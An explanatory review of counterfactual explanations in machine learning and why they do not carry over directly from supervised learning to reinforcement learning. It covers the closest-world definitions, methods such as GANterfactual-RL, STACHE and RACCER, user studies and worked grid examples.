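# Why counterfactual explanations do not transfer directly from supervised learning to sequential decision-making

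## What a counterfactual explanation of one prediction assumes

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for another outcome to occur. In machine learning, it usually concerns one output of one model. If a bank's system refuses a loan application, for example, the explanation gives the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions about people. The explanations were meant to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without describing the inside of a model that may have millions of parameters.

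The loan system is a case of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to predict the label of a new input. Reinforcement learning instead trains an agent, a program that takes a sequence of actions in an environment and collects rewards along the way. People who have to trust or repair an agent ask similar questions about it, such as what would have had to differ for the robot not to crash. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that the definition of a counterfactual explanation does not carry over directly to these questions. The difficulty is in defining the "smallest change". For a loan application it is a small edit to a short list of numbers, but for an agent that acts step by step in a world with chance in it, the phrase can mean several things, and each meaning picks out a different alternative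 world.

### The smallest change to a loan application

Suppose a bank scores applicants on two features, annual income and card debt, both in thousands of pounds. The score is income minus twice the debt, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 8 scores 14, so the bank refuses. Six more points would reverse the decision, and there are many ways to find them. Which way is the smallest depends on the ruler:

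| Change | Income | Debt | Features changed | Plain sum of changes | Euclidean distance | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay down debt | 30 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| Raise income | 36 | 8 | 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| Do some of both | 31.2 | 5.6 | 2 | 3.6 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

The weighted sum divides each change by the typical spread of that feature among applicants, assumed in the table to be 10 for income and 2 for debt. Under the same scoring rule, paying down debt is the smallest change by the plain sum, the mixed change is the smallest by Euclidean distance, and the higher income is the smallest by the weighted sum, because an extra £6,000 is a modest difference among people whose incomes vary widely.

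Wachter and colleagues turn the search into an optimisation problem. Write x for the actual input, x′ for the altered one, f for the trained model with its weights w held fixed, and y′ for the output the person wants. The counterfactual is the x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f_w(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first part is a prediction term, which shrinks to zero as the altered input's output approaches the desired one. The second is a distance term, which grows as x′ moves away from x. The number λ sets the weight of the prediction term relative to the distance term. In the loan example, with y′ = 20 and squared Euclidean distance, λ = 1 puts the minimum at a score of 19, which is still refused, because gaining the last point would add more to the distance term than it would remove from the prediction term. Raising λ to 10 brings the score to 19.88, and raising it to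 100 brings it to 19.99. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem, increase λ, and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. They also start the search from several random points, since different starts can end in different minima, and those minima can serve as a set of alternative explanations.

They recommend using the weighted sum as the distance, with each feature's median absolute deviation (the median gap between the feature's values and their median) as its spread. A change of a given size then adds less to the distance when the feature is highly variable. This distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation given to the applicant shorter.

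Their experiment on law students shows how much a counterfactual depends on the choice of distance function. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, unweighted squared distance produced a counterfactual with a grade-point average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Another student's counterfactual had a grade-point average of −1.6. Under the weighted sum, the first student's grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. The search also gave race, which the data code as 0 or 1, fractional and negative values until they restricted it to 0 or 1.

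### The closest possible world

Wachter and colleagues call the thing they are looking for the "closest possible world". The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 book on counterfactuals opens with the claim that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. As Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, recounts, Lewis took this to be a claim about states of affairs in which kangaroos lack tails and which otherwise resemble the actual one as much as the lack of tails permits. The general condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives it, is that "if A were the case, C would be the case" holds when some world with both A and C is closer to actuality than any world with A and without C. (It also holds, trivially, when A is impossible.)

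Lewis's notion of closeness involved much more than the distance between two rows of data. It included similarity in both the laws of nature and particular facts. On what he called the standard interpretation, the past stays the same until about the moment of the supposed change. A small "miracle" then brings the change about, and the actual laws hold from then on.

Wachter and colleagues keep the idea of closeness but drop most of this apparatus. They liken their method more to the "mini-surgeries" of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who models causes as equations and alters one variable at a time, than to Lewis's miracles. Their method does not require knowing the causal structure of the world. They leave open which distance is right, noting that philosophers have not agreed on one. They also doubt that the single closest world is always the one to report, since a person may learn more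 from several nearby worlds. Dropping the apparatus loses little for a loan application, because the model's input is a single form, with no earlier or later steps in which laws and history could matter.

### Measures of a good counterfactual

Choosing counterfactuals by closeness alone can also produce useless explanations. Wachter and colleagues give the example of image classifiers, where a change too slight for a person to notice can flip the label, apparently because the altered picture falls just outside the space of real images. They conclude that whether a counterfactual describes a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original input.

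Later work therefore judges counterfactuals by several measures, five of which recur. *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on a software package of the same name, defines them. A counterfactual has validity if the altered input gets the desired output, proximity if it is close to the original, and sparsity if it differs from the original in only a few features. Plausibility means that it looks like realistic data. Actionability means that it does not alter features nobody can change, such as country of birth, and keeps the others within a sensible range.

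*RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing methods, shows how researchers now measure these properties. Validity is the share of cases in which a method reaches the desired class. Proximity is the average Euclidean distance between the original and the counterfactual, sparsity is the average number of features changed, and plausibility is the average distance from the counterfactual to its nearest neighbours in the training data. The framework treats actionability as a restriction on the search, holding sex and age fixed in a test on census income data.

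The measures conflict with one another. An input very close to the original tends to get nearly the same prediction, so proximity works against validity. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, notes that altering fewer features can require a larger change overall. In the loan table, for example, the mixed change has the shortest Euclidean distance but is the only one that alters both features. There is also no settled view of which measures belong in the definition. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) deals with recourse, the actions a person could take to get a different decision. It treats actionability and causal constraints as hard limits, proximity and sparsity as preferences, and plausibility as desirable but optional.

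### Four assumptions

Counterfactual explanation works for the loan because of four facts about the setting. One is that cases are independent. The bank's model scores each application separately, so changing this applicant's income from 30 to 36 doesn't change the next application, and today's decision doesn't affect tomorrow's inputs.

The method also assumes that features can be edited directly. The search changes a 30 on the form to 36 and holds everything else constant. Wachter and colleagues concede that this amounts to "naive assumptions that variables are independent of one another". They defend it on the grounds that a person checking a file for mistakes can correct one entry alone, and that an accurate causal model of how, say, age, pregnancies and body mass index depend on one another would be very hard to build and even harder to explain to a lay audience.

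The defence works well for auditing a file but less well for giving advice. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) stresses that whether someone can act on a suggestion depends on that person's capabilities, and *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) objects that existing methods rely on proxies for this. Requiring a counterfactual to lie near observed data helps to show that it could describe some person, but falls well short of showing that this applicant could become that person. Even so, the score does not depend on how the applicant's circumstances changed, so an income of 36 earns the same points whether it came from a promotion or a second job.

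The third assumption is that an edit has a deterministic effect on the output. The trained model is a fixed function, so an applicant with an income of 36 and a debt of 8 scores exactly 20 for as long as the bank keeps its rule. The model also produces only one output, so "another outcome" can only mean a score of at least 20.

### An agent that acts in steps

The usual model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is the rule that maps the agent's state to its action. An episode is one recorded run of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, though many formulations, including Gajcin and Dusparic's, give later rewards less weight. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making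 Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) write the transition probability as P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) and the outcome of an episode as the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ) over its steps.

A policy looks a lot like a classifier. It takes a description of a situation and returns one of a fixed set of answers, and Gajcin and Dusparic themselves remark on the similarity. So the obvious move is to treat the state as the loan form and the action as the decision. A small example shows what happens. A delivery robot moves on this grid:

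| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | charger | | | |
| Middle row | start | | | delivery point |
| Bottom row | ditch | ditch | ditch | ditch |

Every move subtracts 1 point. Reaching the delivery point adds 10 and falling into the ditch subtracts 10, and either one ends the episode. At each step there is a 0.2 chance that a gust carries the robot to the cell directly below, whatever move it was attempting. The state has three features: column, row, and a battery reading of low or full. With a low battery, the policy always picks "right". With a full battery, it picks "up" in the middle row so that the robot travels along the top row, where a gust can only drop it to the middle.

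In the recorded episode, the robot starts with a low battery and moves right to column 2. It tries to move right again, but a gust blows it into the ditch, and the return is −12. With the loan method, we can explain the choice to go right at column 2 by noting that the policy would have picked "up" if the battery had been full. This counterfactual is valid and changes one feature.

However, the edited state contradicts the robot's history. The robot is in column 2 after one move with a full battery, though it started with a low battery and has never visited the charger. A loan form has no sequence of earlier states for an edit to contradict. In the robot's task, each state results from the previous state and action, so the input that the method edits depends on earlier decisions. If the first move were "up" then, barring a gust, the robot would make its second decision in the top left corner,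 a state that the recorded episode never contained.

The battery also cannot be set to full directly. To stand in column 2 with a full charge, the robot would have to visit the charger and come back. The safest route takes four moves (up, left, right and down), and a gust during the first would put the robot in the ditch. The two states differ in only one feature, but they are four actions apart. This number of actions is the temporal distance, which has no equivalent in the loan case.

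Changing an action also doesn't guarantee a particular outcome. If the robot chooses "up" instead of "right" at column 2, it reaches the top row with probability 0.8 and falls into the ditch with probability 0.2. Even with nothing changed, the same policy from the same start delivers its parcel and earns 7 points with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, about 0.51, and falls into the ditch the rest of the time, so one bad episode is weak evidence of a bad choice.

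An explanation of an agent's behaviour can address either the action the policy produces at each step or the return the episode produces. The battery edit changes one action but leaves open whether the return would have been better, so it doesn't explain why the parcel never arrived. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, instead look for the smallest change to the whole policy that would bring its expected return to a chosen target. Their objective has two terms, like that of the loan method. One penalises the gap between the policy's expected return and the target, and the other penalises the distance between the new policy and the old. The two-part form is therefore easy to apply to agents, but the person using it must still choose what should change.

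### Chance in the alternative world

Would going up at column 2 have saved the robot? An MDP cannot say. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that transition probabilities are enough for predicting future states and designing policies, but not for working out what would have happened in a recorded episode under a different action. For that they add a structural causal model, a set of equations that fix each variable from its causes plus a noise variable standing for chance. The equation for the next state is

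$$S_{t+1} = g(S_t, A_t, U_t)$$

where U is the noise and g is an ordinary function with no randomness of its own. On the grid, U records whether a gust blows at that step. Once the state, the action and the gust are fixed, so is the next cell.

This equation gives two different probabilities. One is the interventional probability, which is the chance of a result if an action is taken afresh, ignoring what happened in this episode. For "up" at column 2, this probability of staying out of the ditch is 0.8, because a new attempt draws a new gust.

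The counterfactual probability is the chance of a result had another action been taken in this episode, given what was observed in it. The robot tried to go right and landed in the ditch, so there must have been a gust. If we keep that gust, replace "right" with "up" and run the equation again, the gust still carries the robot down, so the counterfactual probability of staying out of the ditch is 0. The full battery would have changed the robot's action, but the robot would still have landed in the ditch at that step.

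On the grid, we can identify the noise value exactly from the fall. More often, an observed step only narrows down the possible noise values, and the calculation averages over those that remain, weighted by their probability given the observation. The counterfactual probability of reaching s′ is the share of that weight on noise values for which g returns s′.

The answer of 0 also assumes that a single gust affects every possible move in the same way. The transition probabilities do not contain this information, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Tsirtsis and colleagues use the Gumbel-max model, a standard choice for discrete states.

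### Three definitions of a nearby world

Three definitions of the closest possible world for an agent give three different worlds on the grid. Under the edited-state definition, the closest world is a state with similar features in which the policy picks another action, such as column 2 with a full battery. Under the reachable-state definition, it is a state connected to the actual one by a few likely actions. The best candidate on the grid is the start cell with a full battery, three moves away by up, left and down. Under the changed-action definition, it is the recorded episode with at most k actions changed and the same chance events. In this version, the robot goes up at its first step, the gust still blows at the second, and the robot drops from the charger back to the start cell instead of into the ditch.

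## The view that the definition carries over: edit the agent's state

The edited-state definition looks for a similar state in which the policy picks another action, and so keeps the loan method almost intact. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler et al., 2023) illustrates it with the Atari game Pacman. Pacman goes left, although the fastest path to a pill in the top right corner starts to the right. A viewer cannot tell whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or has failed to recognise the path. The ghost can be removed from the screen without explaining how it could have left. The same agent then goes right, which suggests that the ghost was the reason it went left.

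### A policy as a function

The argument for this view is that a policy resembles a classifier. In an MDP, the policy reads only the current state, so the past can affect the action only through its effect on that state. The policy is therefore a function of the state, and the way to find what in the state drove an action is to vary the input and observe the output. Gajcin and Dusparic reject the edited state as a general definition, but they accept the comparison and note that researchers have already adapted several tools from classifiers to policies, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. In their view, explanations based on state features suit deterministic tasks with a single goal and a single objective.

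On this view it also doesn't matter whether the edited state can occur in play, since the function has a value there either way. Testing an agent on impossible states can even expose problems that possible states don't. Gajcin and Dusparic recount an experiment in which researchers added pixels to Atari screens that indicated the move an expert would most likely make. The agent trained on these screens played well, so its score didn't reveal that it was relying on the hint. A saliency map, made by blurring parts of the screen and checking how the agent's decision changed, did. In ordinary play the hint always matches the expert's move, so it is hard to tell from recorded frames alone which of the two the agent is following, but an edited screen can show the difference.

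The weak point in this argument is that a neural network produces an output for any input, including inputs unlike its training data. An agent's strange response to an impossible screen may reveal a flaw that also affects normal play, or it may never matter. Methods that edit states therefore try to keep the edited states realistic, even though the definition doesn't require it.

### Searching the agent's internal representation

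Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) introduced this approach in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They write s for the actual state and a′ for the action the edited state should produce. An Atari agent's state is a picture, and editing its pixels directly works badly. When they tried an existing method for image classifiers, it either returned the original screen or covered it with "snow".

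They search the agent's latent space instead, meaning the list of numbers into which its network condenses the screen. They split the trained network in two. The first part, A, turns a screen into 256 numbers, z = A(s), and the second part, π, turns those numbers into a probability for each action. Many points in such a space correspond to no realistic screen, so they train a further pair of networks, an encoder E_w and a decoder D_w, to translate z into a more compact code z_w with fewer of these holes. The search then looks for

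$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w}\ \lVert z_w - E_w(A(s))\rVert_2^2 + \log\big(1-\pi(D_w(z_w),a')\big)$$

The first term grows as the new code moves away from the code of the actual screen, and the second falls as the wanted action becomes more probable. The formula has the same two parts as the loan method, but it measures distance inside the agent's own representation. It relaxes a stricter problem that required a′ to be the most probable action, so it favors a change of action but does not guarantee one.

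The search produces a code, which a generator network turns into a picture. The generator's inputs are a 16-number summary of the original screen and the action probabilities that follow from the new code. During training, a discriminator network is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from the summary, while the network that produces the summary is trained to make that prediction fail. As a result, the summary holds the parts of the screen that do not affect the agent's choice, and the generator must infer the rest from the action probabilities.

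In a Space Invaders example from the longer version of the work, the agent moves left and shoots on the real screen, but moves right if an enemy is removed. In Q*bert, where the player hops between cubes to recolour them, the agent would have jumped to the upper left if the cube to its upper right had already been yellow.

Olson and colleagues then asked 30 people without machine-learning expertise to rate 30 Space Invaders images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and generated frames was not statistically significant, but with only 30 participants, this is weak evidence that people couldn't tell them apart. After seeing ten counterfactuals, 15 participants rated their understanding of the agent higher than before, 8 rated it lower and 7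 rated it the same (p = 0.098).

### Spotting a flawed agent

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) replaced self-rated understanding, which is subjective, with a task that had a right answer. They trained two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal scores and hid the player's ship from one of them. Sixty non-experts watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning and what it could not see. The participants then studied 20 screenshots, ten per agent, each shown beside a counterfactual and a picture highlighting the differences. For each screenshot, they ticked the objects the agent seemed to attend to. Finally, they saw a tally of their ticks and answered the original questions again.

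Half the participants saw generated counterfactuals. The other half saw real frames from a set of 25 million recorded ones. Each was the frame closest to the original in the agent's latent space among those where the agent had acted differently.

| Counterfactuals shown | Picked the flawed agent before | Picked it after | Named the flaw before | Named it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated screens | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
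| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |

The drop from 63% to 47% could be chance (p = 0.14), but the improvement with generated screens is too large to be explained by chance. This is the best experimental support for the edited-state view, because screens that had never occurred helped people more than real ones. The real screens were often very different from the one in question, with many enemies added or removed or the game reset. In one, the ship had also moved, which hid the flaw participants were looking for.

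However, the result has two limits. The real frames were close to the original in latent space but could be any number of moves away from it, so the study did not test states that the agent could reach in a few actions. The task also suited the method unusually well, because the ship never moved in the generated counterfactuals for the flawed agent and participants only had to notice which object stayed still. As Huber and colleagues point out, this requires the generated picture to leave one irrelevant object unchanged, but not to show how the relevant objects must change.

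### Translating between action classes

Huber and colleagues wanted counterfactuals that could also convey an agent's strategy. They borrow from image-to-image translation, in which a network learns, for instance, to turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the background alone. They sort screens into classes by the action the agent chooses on them:

$$A_i = \{s \in S : \pi(s) = a_i\}$$

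To explain why the agent went left, the network translates the actual screen from the "left" class into the "right" class. They adapt StarGAN, an existing system for translating among several classes, in which a generator G learns to minimise

$$L_G = L_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log D_{cls}(a'\mid G(s,a'))\big] + \lambda_{rec}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1\big]$$

The first term penalises screens that a discriminator network can tell from real ones. The second uses the same discriminator to predict the agent's action on the new screen, and falls as the predicted probability of a′ rises. The third penalises any difference between the original screen and the result of translating it to the new class and back. This discourages needless changes, because the generator must be able to undo them. But no term measures the distance between the original and edited screens,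 so the "smallest change" is an expected by-product of training. The method needs only a record of screens and actions, not access to the agent's internals.

Their user study used three Pacman agents trained on different rewards. One used the game's normal scoring, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most points, one earned points only for power pills, and one earned a point for every step it survived. Participants recruited online saw five important screens per agent and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. The maximum score was three points across the three agents. The 30 people who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.8, the 28 who saw counterfactuals made by Olson and colleagues' method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw the new ones averaged 1.65. The group that saw the new counterfactuals scored significantly higher than both the control group (p = 0.001) and the group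 that saw the older method's (p = 0.038).

Each group started with 30 people. People were excluded for reasons that included never looking at the counterfactuals. This rule could remove inattentive people from the two explanation groups but not from the control group, so the true benefit may be somewhat smaller. The groups did equally well on a second task, in which participants chose which agent should play on their behalf, either to score points or to survive. The new counterfactuals did not make people more satisfied with the explanation, and those who saw the older kind were less satisfied than those who saw none. Some participants complained about visual artefacts.

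### Does the edited screen change the action?

Huber and colleagues measured validity by feeding the edited screens back to the agents. Their own screens produced the wanted action in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for the earlier method. By this measure, most of the earlier method's screens were invalid, even though the method had helped people find the flawed agent.

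Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, later compared both methods with their own, which uses a saliency map to confine the edits to influential pixels. Their results for Space Invaders reverse the order:

| Method | Validity as measured by Huber and colleagues | Validity as measured by Samadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues' latent search | 17–18% | 71–100% |
| GANterfactual-RL | 53–70% | 30–35% |
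| SAFE-RL | not tested | 46–57% |

The two teams used different agents, which may explain part of the gap. The latent search's high scores are also less impressive than they look. Samadi and colleagues report that in Space Invaders and Ms Pacman it overfitted and repeatedly produced the same scenes. A single scene in which the agent always moves right would be valid for every question about moving right, but would explain nothing about the screen the user asked about.

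One difficulty is that these agents receive the last four frames together, because a single frame doesn't show which way a bullet is travelling. Huber and colleagues edit only the latest frame and give the agent four copies of it, so nothing in the input moves. Samadi and colleagues object that this can mislead the agent, and they edit all four frames. The edited frames then have to be consistent with one another. In a driving task, for example, the cars must move between frames as real cars could. So even when the question is only about a function, the function's input can contain a short history, and an edit has to keep that history plausible.

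### Exact search over named features

Many of these difficulties come from working with pictures. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, apply the edited-state definition to tasks whose states are short lists of named features, which allows an exact search. Their measure of nearness adds up two kinds of difference:

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j\ \text{numerical}} |x_j - x'_j| \;+ \sum_{j\ \text{categorical}} \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x'_j]$$

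A numerical feature, such as a coordinate, adds the size of its change to the distance between states, and a categorical feature, such as a colour, adds 1 if it changes. The search starts at the actual state and computes the policy's action in every state one unit away. If a state's action is unchanged, the search moves on to that state's neighbours, but if the action differs, it records the state as a counterfactual and doesn't continue from it.

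This produces the minimal counterfactuals, which are the nearest states in which the agent takes a different action, and the robustness region, which is the connected set of states around the actual one in which the action stays the same. For the delivery robot in column 2 with a low battery, the only minimal counterfactual is the same cell with a full battery, at distance 1. The robustness region includes every other low-battery cell where the robot can still act, so the robot's position doesn't affect its choice while its battery is low. Every counterfactual the search returns is valid because the search queries the policy itself.

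Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on Taxi, a small grid task in which a cab collects a passenger and drives to a destination, with policies saved at three stages of training. In one state, the cab is on the passenger's square and should pick them up. The untrained policy drove north into a wall, and its robustness region was nine states with no clear pattern. The half-trained and fully trained policies both chose "pickup", with a region of three states that differed only in the destination. Moving either the cab or the passenger changed their action, as it should.

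In another state, the cab had to drive south towards the passenger. The half-trained policy went north, and any single change to the state altered its action. The fully trained policy went south across a region of 125 states. A small region can therefore indicate precision or confusion, depending on the action, and a reader has to know the task to tell which. In a MiniGrid task where the agent crosses an empty room to reach a goal, the method found a spot where a trained agent moved forward but would have turned after almost any change to its position or direction, a sensitivity that its reward curve did not show.

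The result is exact only relative to a list of features that the user draws up. Moving the passenger between any two landmarks counts as 1, while driving the cab between them counts as 1 for every cell. A different list could give a different nearest state, just as a different distance measure gave the loan applicant different advice. The search also becomes slow when the region is large, so Elashkin and Grumberg offer a version that stops once it has found all the nearest counterfactuals. They tested the method only on policies, so we don't know whether its output helps people.

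### What an edited state leaves out

Gajcin and Dusparic's main objection is that the causes of an action can lie in earlier steps. In their example, an agent must pick up a key of any colour and take it to the lock of the same colour. It may be going right because it picked up the blue key some time ago. Holding the blue key is part of the current state, so an edit that swapped the key would show that the choice depends on it. But the edit takes the key as given and cannot explain how the agent came to be holding it. Similarly, the battery edit shows why the delivery robot went right at column 2, but not that the charger was one move from where it started. Olson and colleagues say that they do not try to explain the long-term effects of following a policy.

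Users also cannot tell from the method whether the pictured state could arise. Sometimes the image is visibly wrong. One of Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals for the submarine game Seaquest shows two submarines, which never occurs in the training data. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a generated screen where the agent supposedly chooses "move left" even though Ms Pacman is missing.

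Other impossible states look ordinary. In a Seaquest example from *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), removing half of the oxygen bar makes the agent stay at the surface instead of diving and firing. This is good evidence that the agent takes its oxygen level into account. But in actual play, oxygen drains over many steps, and the sharks and divers move during those steps. The edit lowers the oxygen and leaves them where they were.

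Researchers can count such failures when the features have names. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, adapted GANterfactual-RL to a simulated bike-sharing network. They found that 18% of its edited states broke basic constraints, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for, whereas methods that search only reachable states produced no violations. Elashkin and Grumberg openly accept unreachable states so that they can probe the policy's logic in situations that may never arise in play. In Taxi, for example, 96 of the 500 states never occur.

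Even a state that can occur may be several actions away, as the full battery was for the delivery robot. These methods don't prevent this, because distance in latent space, round-trip translation error and the number of changed features don't depend on how many actions the agent would need to reach the state.

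## The view that the alternative state must be reachable

Under the reachable-state definition, an alternative state is near the actual one when a few likely actions connect the two, even if they look quite different. Gajcin and Dusparic argued for this idea in their survey, and Gajcin (2025) formalized it in the doctoral thesis *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*.

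### Why similar features are not enough

The survey's main example is a chess position. A user asks in what position moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be best. A method built for classifiers returns a board that closely resembles the actual one but cannot be reached from it by legal moves. The new board can still be valid, sparse and realistic by the usual measures.

Counterfactual methods for loan applications use feature similarity as a rough guide to how easily an applicant could get from one state to another, because the data contain nothing better. In sequential decision-making, the environment's rules are a better guide because they determine which state follows each action. They also keep features consistent with one another, since an agent's actions change features together. A method for loan applications, by contrast, can raise an applicant's level of education without changing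 their age unless someone adds a constraint to prevent it.

Gajcin gives the example of a farmer who asks an AI system why it predicts a low yield of tomatoes. The answer "If you had planted beans" changes one feature, but the farmer chose the crop at the start of the season. "If you had watered more yesterday" changes a much more recent decision, so it is closer in time to the farmer's current situation.

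Counting actions is not enough either, because an action may rarely work. A rejected loan applicant could become rich enough for approval with one action, buying a lottery ticket, but would probably have to repeat it for a very long time.

The argument for reachability changed between the two works. The survey stresses that advice nobody can follow wastes people's time and damages their trust. This is a good reason for a loan applicant but a weaker one for somebody watching an agent play a game. The thesis, which sets aside advice on how to correct an agent, argues instead that a state the agent could never encounter does not represent its behaviour and can mislead. Elashkin and Grumberg, by contrast, accept such states. An unreachable state misleads only if the viewer thinks it could have happened.

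### Five requirements

Gajcin defines the closest possible world for an agent by five requirements:

| Requirement | What the alternative state must satisfy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The agent takes the action asked about, or another chosen outcome occurs | Otherwise the state does not answer the question |
| Reachability | Actions lead to it from the actual state or from an earlier state in the episode | An unconnected state may depict an impossible change |
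| Recency | The path to it is short | People tend to explain events by imagining changes to the most recent ones |
| Plausibility | The agent's own policy is likely to take that path | A path the agent would avoid misrepresents its behaviour |
| Certainty of outcome | The path usually works despite chance | A lucky result gives a false idea of what the actions do |

Two of Gajcin's examples illustrate the last two requirements. If a farming system has a policy of avoiding pesticides, "the yield would be higher with more pesticide" does little to explain how that system behaves. If a treatment leads to moderate recovery in 99% of cases and full recovery in 1%, an explanation that shows a fully recovered patient makes the treatment look more effective than it is.

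The thesis drops the actionability requirement. Neither a farmer nor a farming agent can change the temperature, but learning that the agent would have watered differently on a warmer day still helps explain its choice. Gajcin therefore allows changes caused by chance as well as those caused by actions.

The definition also covers both forward counterfactuals, which are states the agent could reach from its current state, and backward counterfactuals, which are states it could have reached from a few steps earlier. Only backward counterfactuals describe how the present could have been different. Forward ones describe when the agent would act differently in future. Psychologists call these prefactuals, and Gajcin cites evidence that people reason differently about the two kinds.

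Plausibility is the hardest requirement to reconcile with the others. Following its own policy, the delivery robot would never recharge its low battery, so it would never reach a state in which it goes up. If we required the policy itself to lead to the alternative state, "up" would have no counterfactual. Plausibility can therefore work only as a preference, weighed against the other requirements.

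### How RACCER scores a path

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, built the first method to follow this approach. It searches for forward counterfactuals only. Because reachability, plausibility and certainty are properties of the path as well as the destination, the method searches over sequences of actions. Write x for the actual state, a′ for the action the user asked about, A for a sequence of actions, and x′ for the state it leads to. RACCER gives each sequence three penalties:

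$$R = \text{length of } A$$

$$F = 1-\prod_i P(a_i\mid x_i)$$

$$S = 1-P[\pi(x')=a']$$

R is the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. F is low when the agent would be likely to choose every action on the path. S is low when the agent usually ends up choosing a′ after the sequence, given that chance may send it somewhere else. The loss is their weighted sum:

$$L(x,A,a') = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

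To calculate F, the method needs a probability for each action. The agents in the experiments learn Q-values, which estimate the return from taking an action in a state and acting well afterwards. RACCER converts these into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(a\mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}}$$

An agent of this type normally takes the action with the highest Q-value every time. The softmax probability therefore measures how close another action came to being the agent's choice, not how often the agent would take it. This probability also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best action unchanged but make the alternatives look far less likely.

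### How the tree search works

Trying every sequence of actions would take too long, so RACCER grows a search tree. The root is the actual state, and each branch is an action. In every round, the search walks down from the root to a leaf. At each node n, it takes the action that maximises

$$Q(n,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}}$$

In this formula, Q(n,a) is the average value, based on their losses, of the states reached so far through action a from node n. N(n) counts visits to the node, and N(n,a) counts how often the search has tried the action there. The second term is large for actions that have seldom been tried, and the constant C sets its weight. The search therefore explores both branches with high average values and branches with few visits.

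At the leaf, the search performs every available action. The same action can lead to different states, so the search places a hidden chance node after each action and samples next states from it. To estimate S for a new state, it replays the whole action sequence from the root ten times and counts how often the agent then chooses a′. It then calculates the losses and updates the values of the nodes above. After 300 rounds, it discards every state in which the agent would not choose a′ and returns the remaining state with the lowest loss.

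### Two states scored by hand

In a small test case, the delivery robot is in column 2 of the middle row with a low battery. It goes right, and the user asks why it did not go up. Two candidate alternative states are the start cell with a full battery and column 2 with a full battery. As in Gajcin's thesis, all three weights are 1 and paths have at most five actions. Suppose also that the softmax gives the robot's preferred move a probability of 0.7 in every state and each of the other three moves 0.1.

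| | Start cell, full battery | Column 2, full battery |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed | 2 | 1 |
| Path | up, left, down | up, left, right, down |
| R: length divided by 5 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| F: unlikely actions | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.999 | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.999 |
| S: uncertain outcome | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.360 | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488 |
| Loss | 1.959 | 2.287 |

The last move on each path is "down", and a gust would also carry the robot down, so the first path needs two steps without a gust and the second needs three. RACCER ranks the start cell higher, while a method that counts changed features ranks column 2 higher.

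F hardly affects the result, because both paths consist mainly of moves the robot would not choose. A product of probabilities also shrinks with every extra step, so F penalises long paths a second time. The thesis later replaced the product with an average. A simple average along each path gives 0.10 for the first and 0.25 for the second, since going right from the charger is a move the robot is likely to choose. Column 2 would then be selected if likelihood had more than about 2.2 times the weight of the other two terms.

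### Tests on two small grids

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER on two games. In Stochastic GridWorld, an agent on a five-by-five board has to shoot a dragon from the same row or column, with nothing between them. Trees and walls stand in the middle column and can grow back after the agent chops them down. In Frozen Lake, the agent walks to a goal across a board with icy squares, where a move sometimes leaves it standing still.

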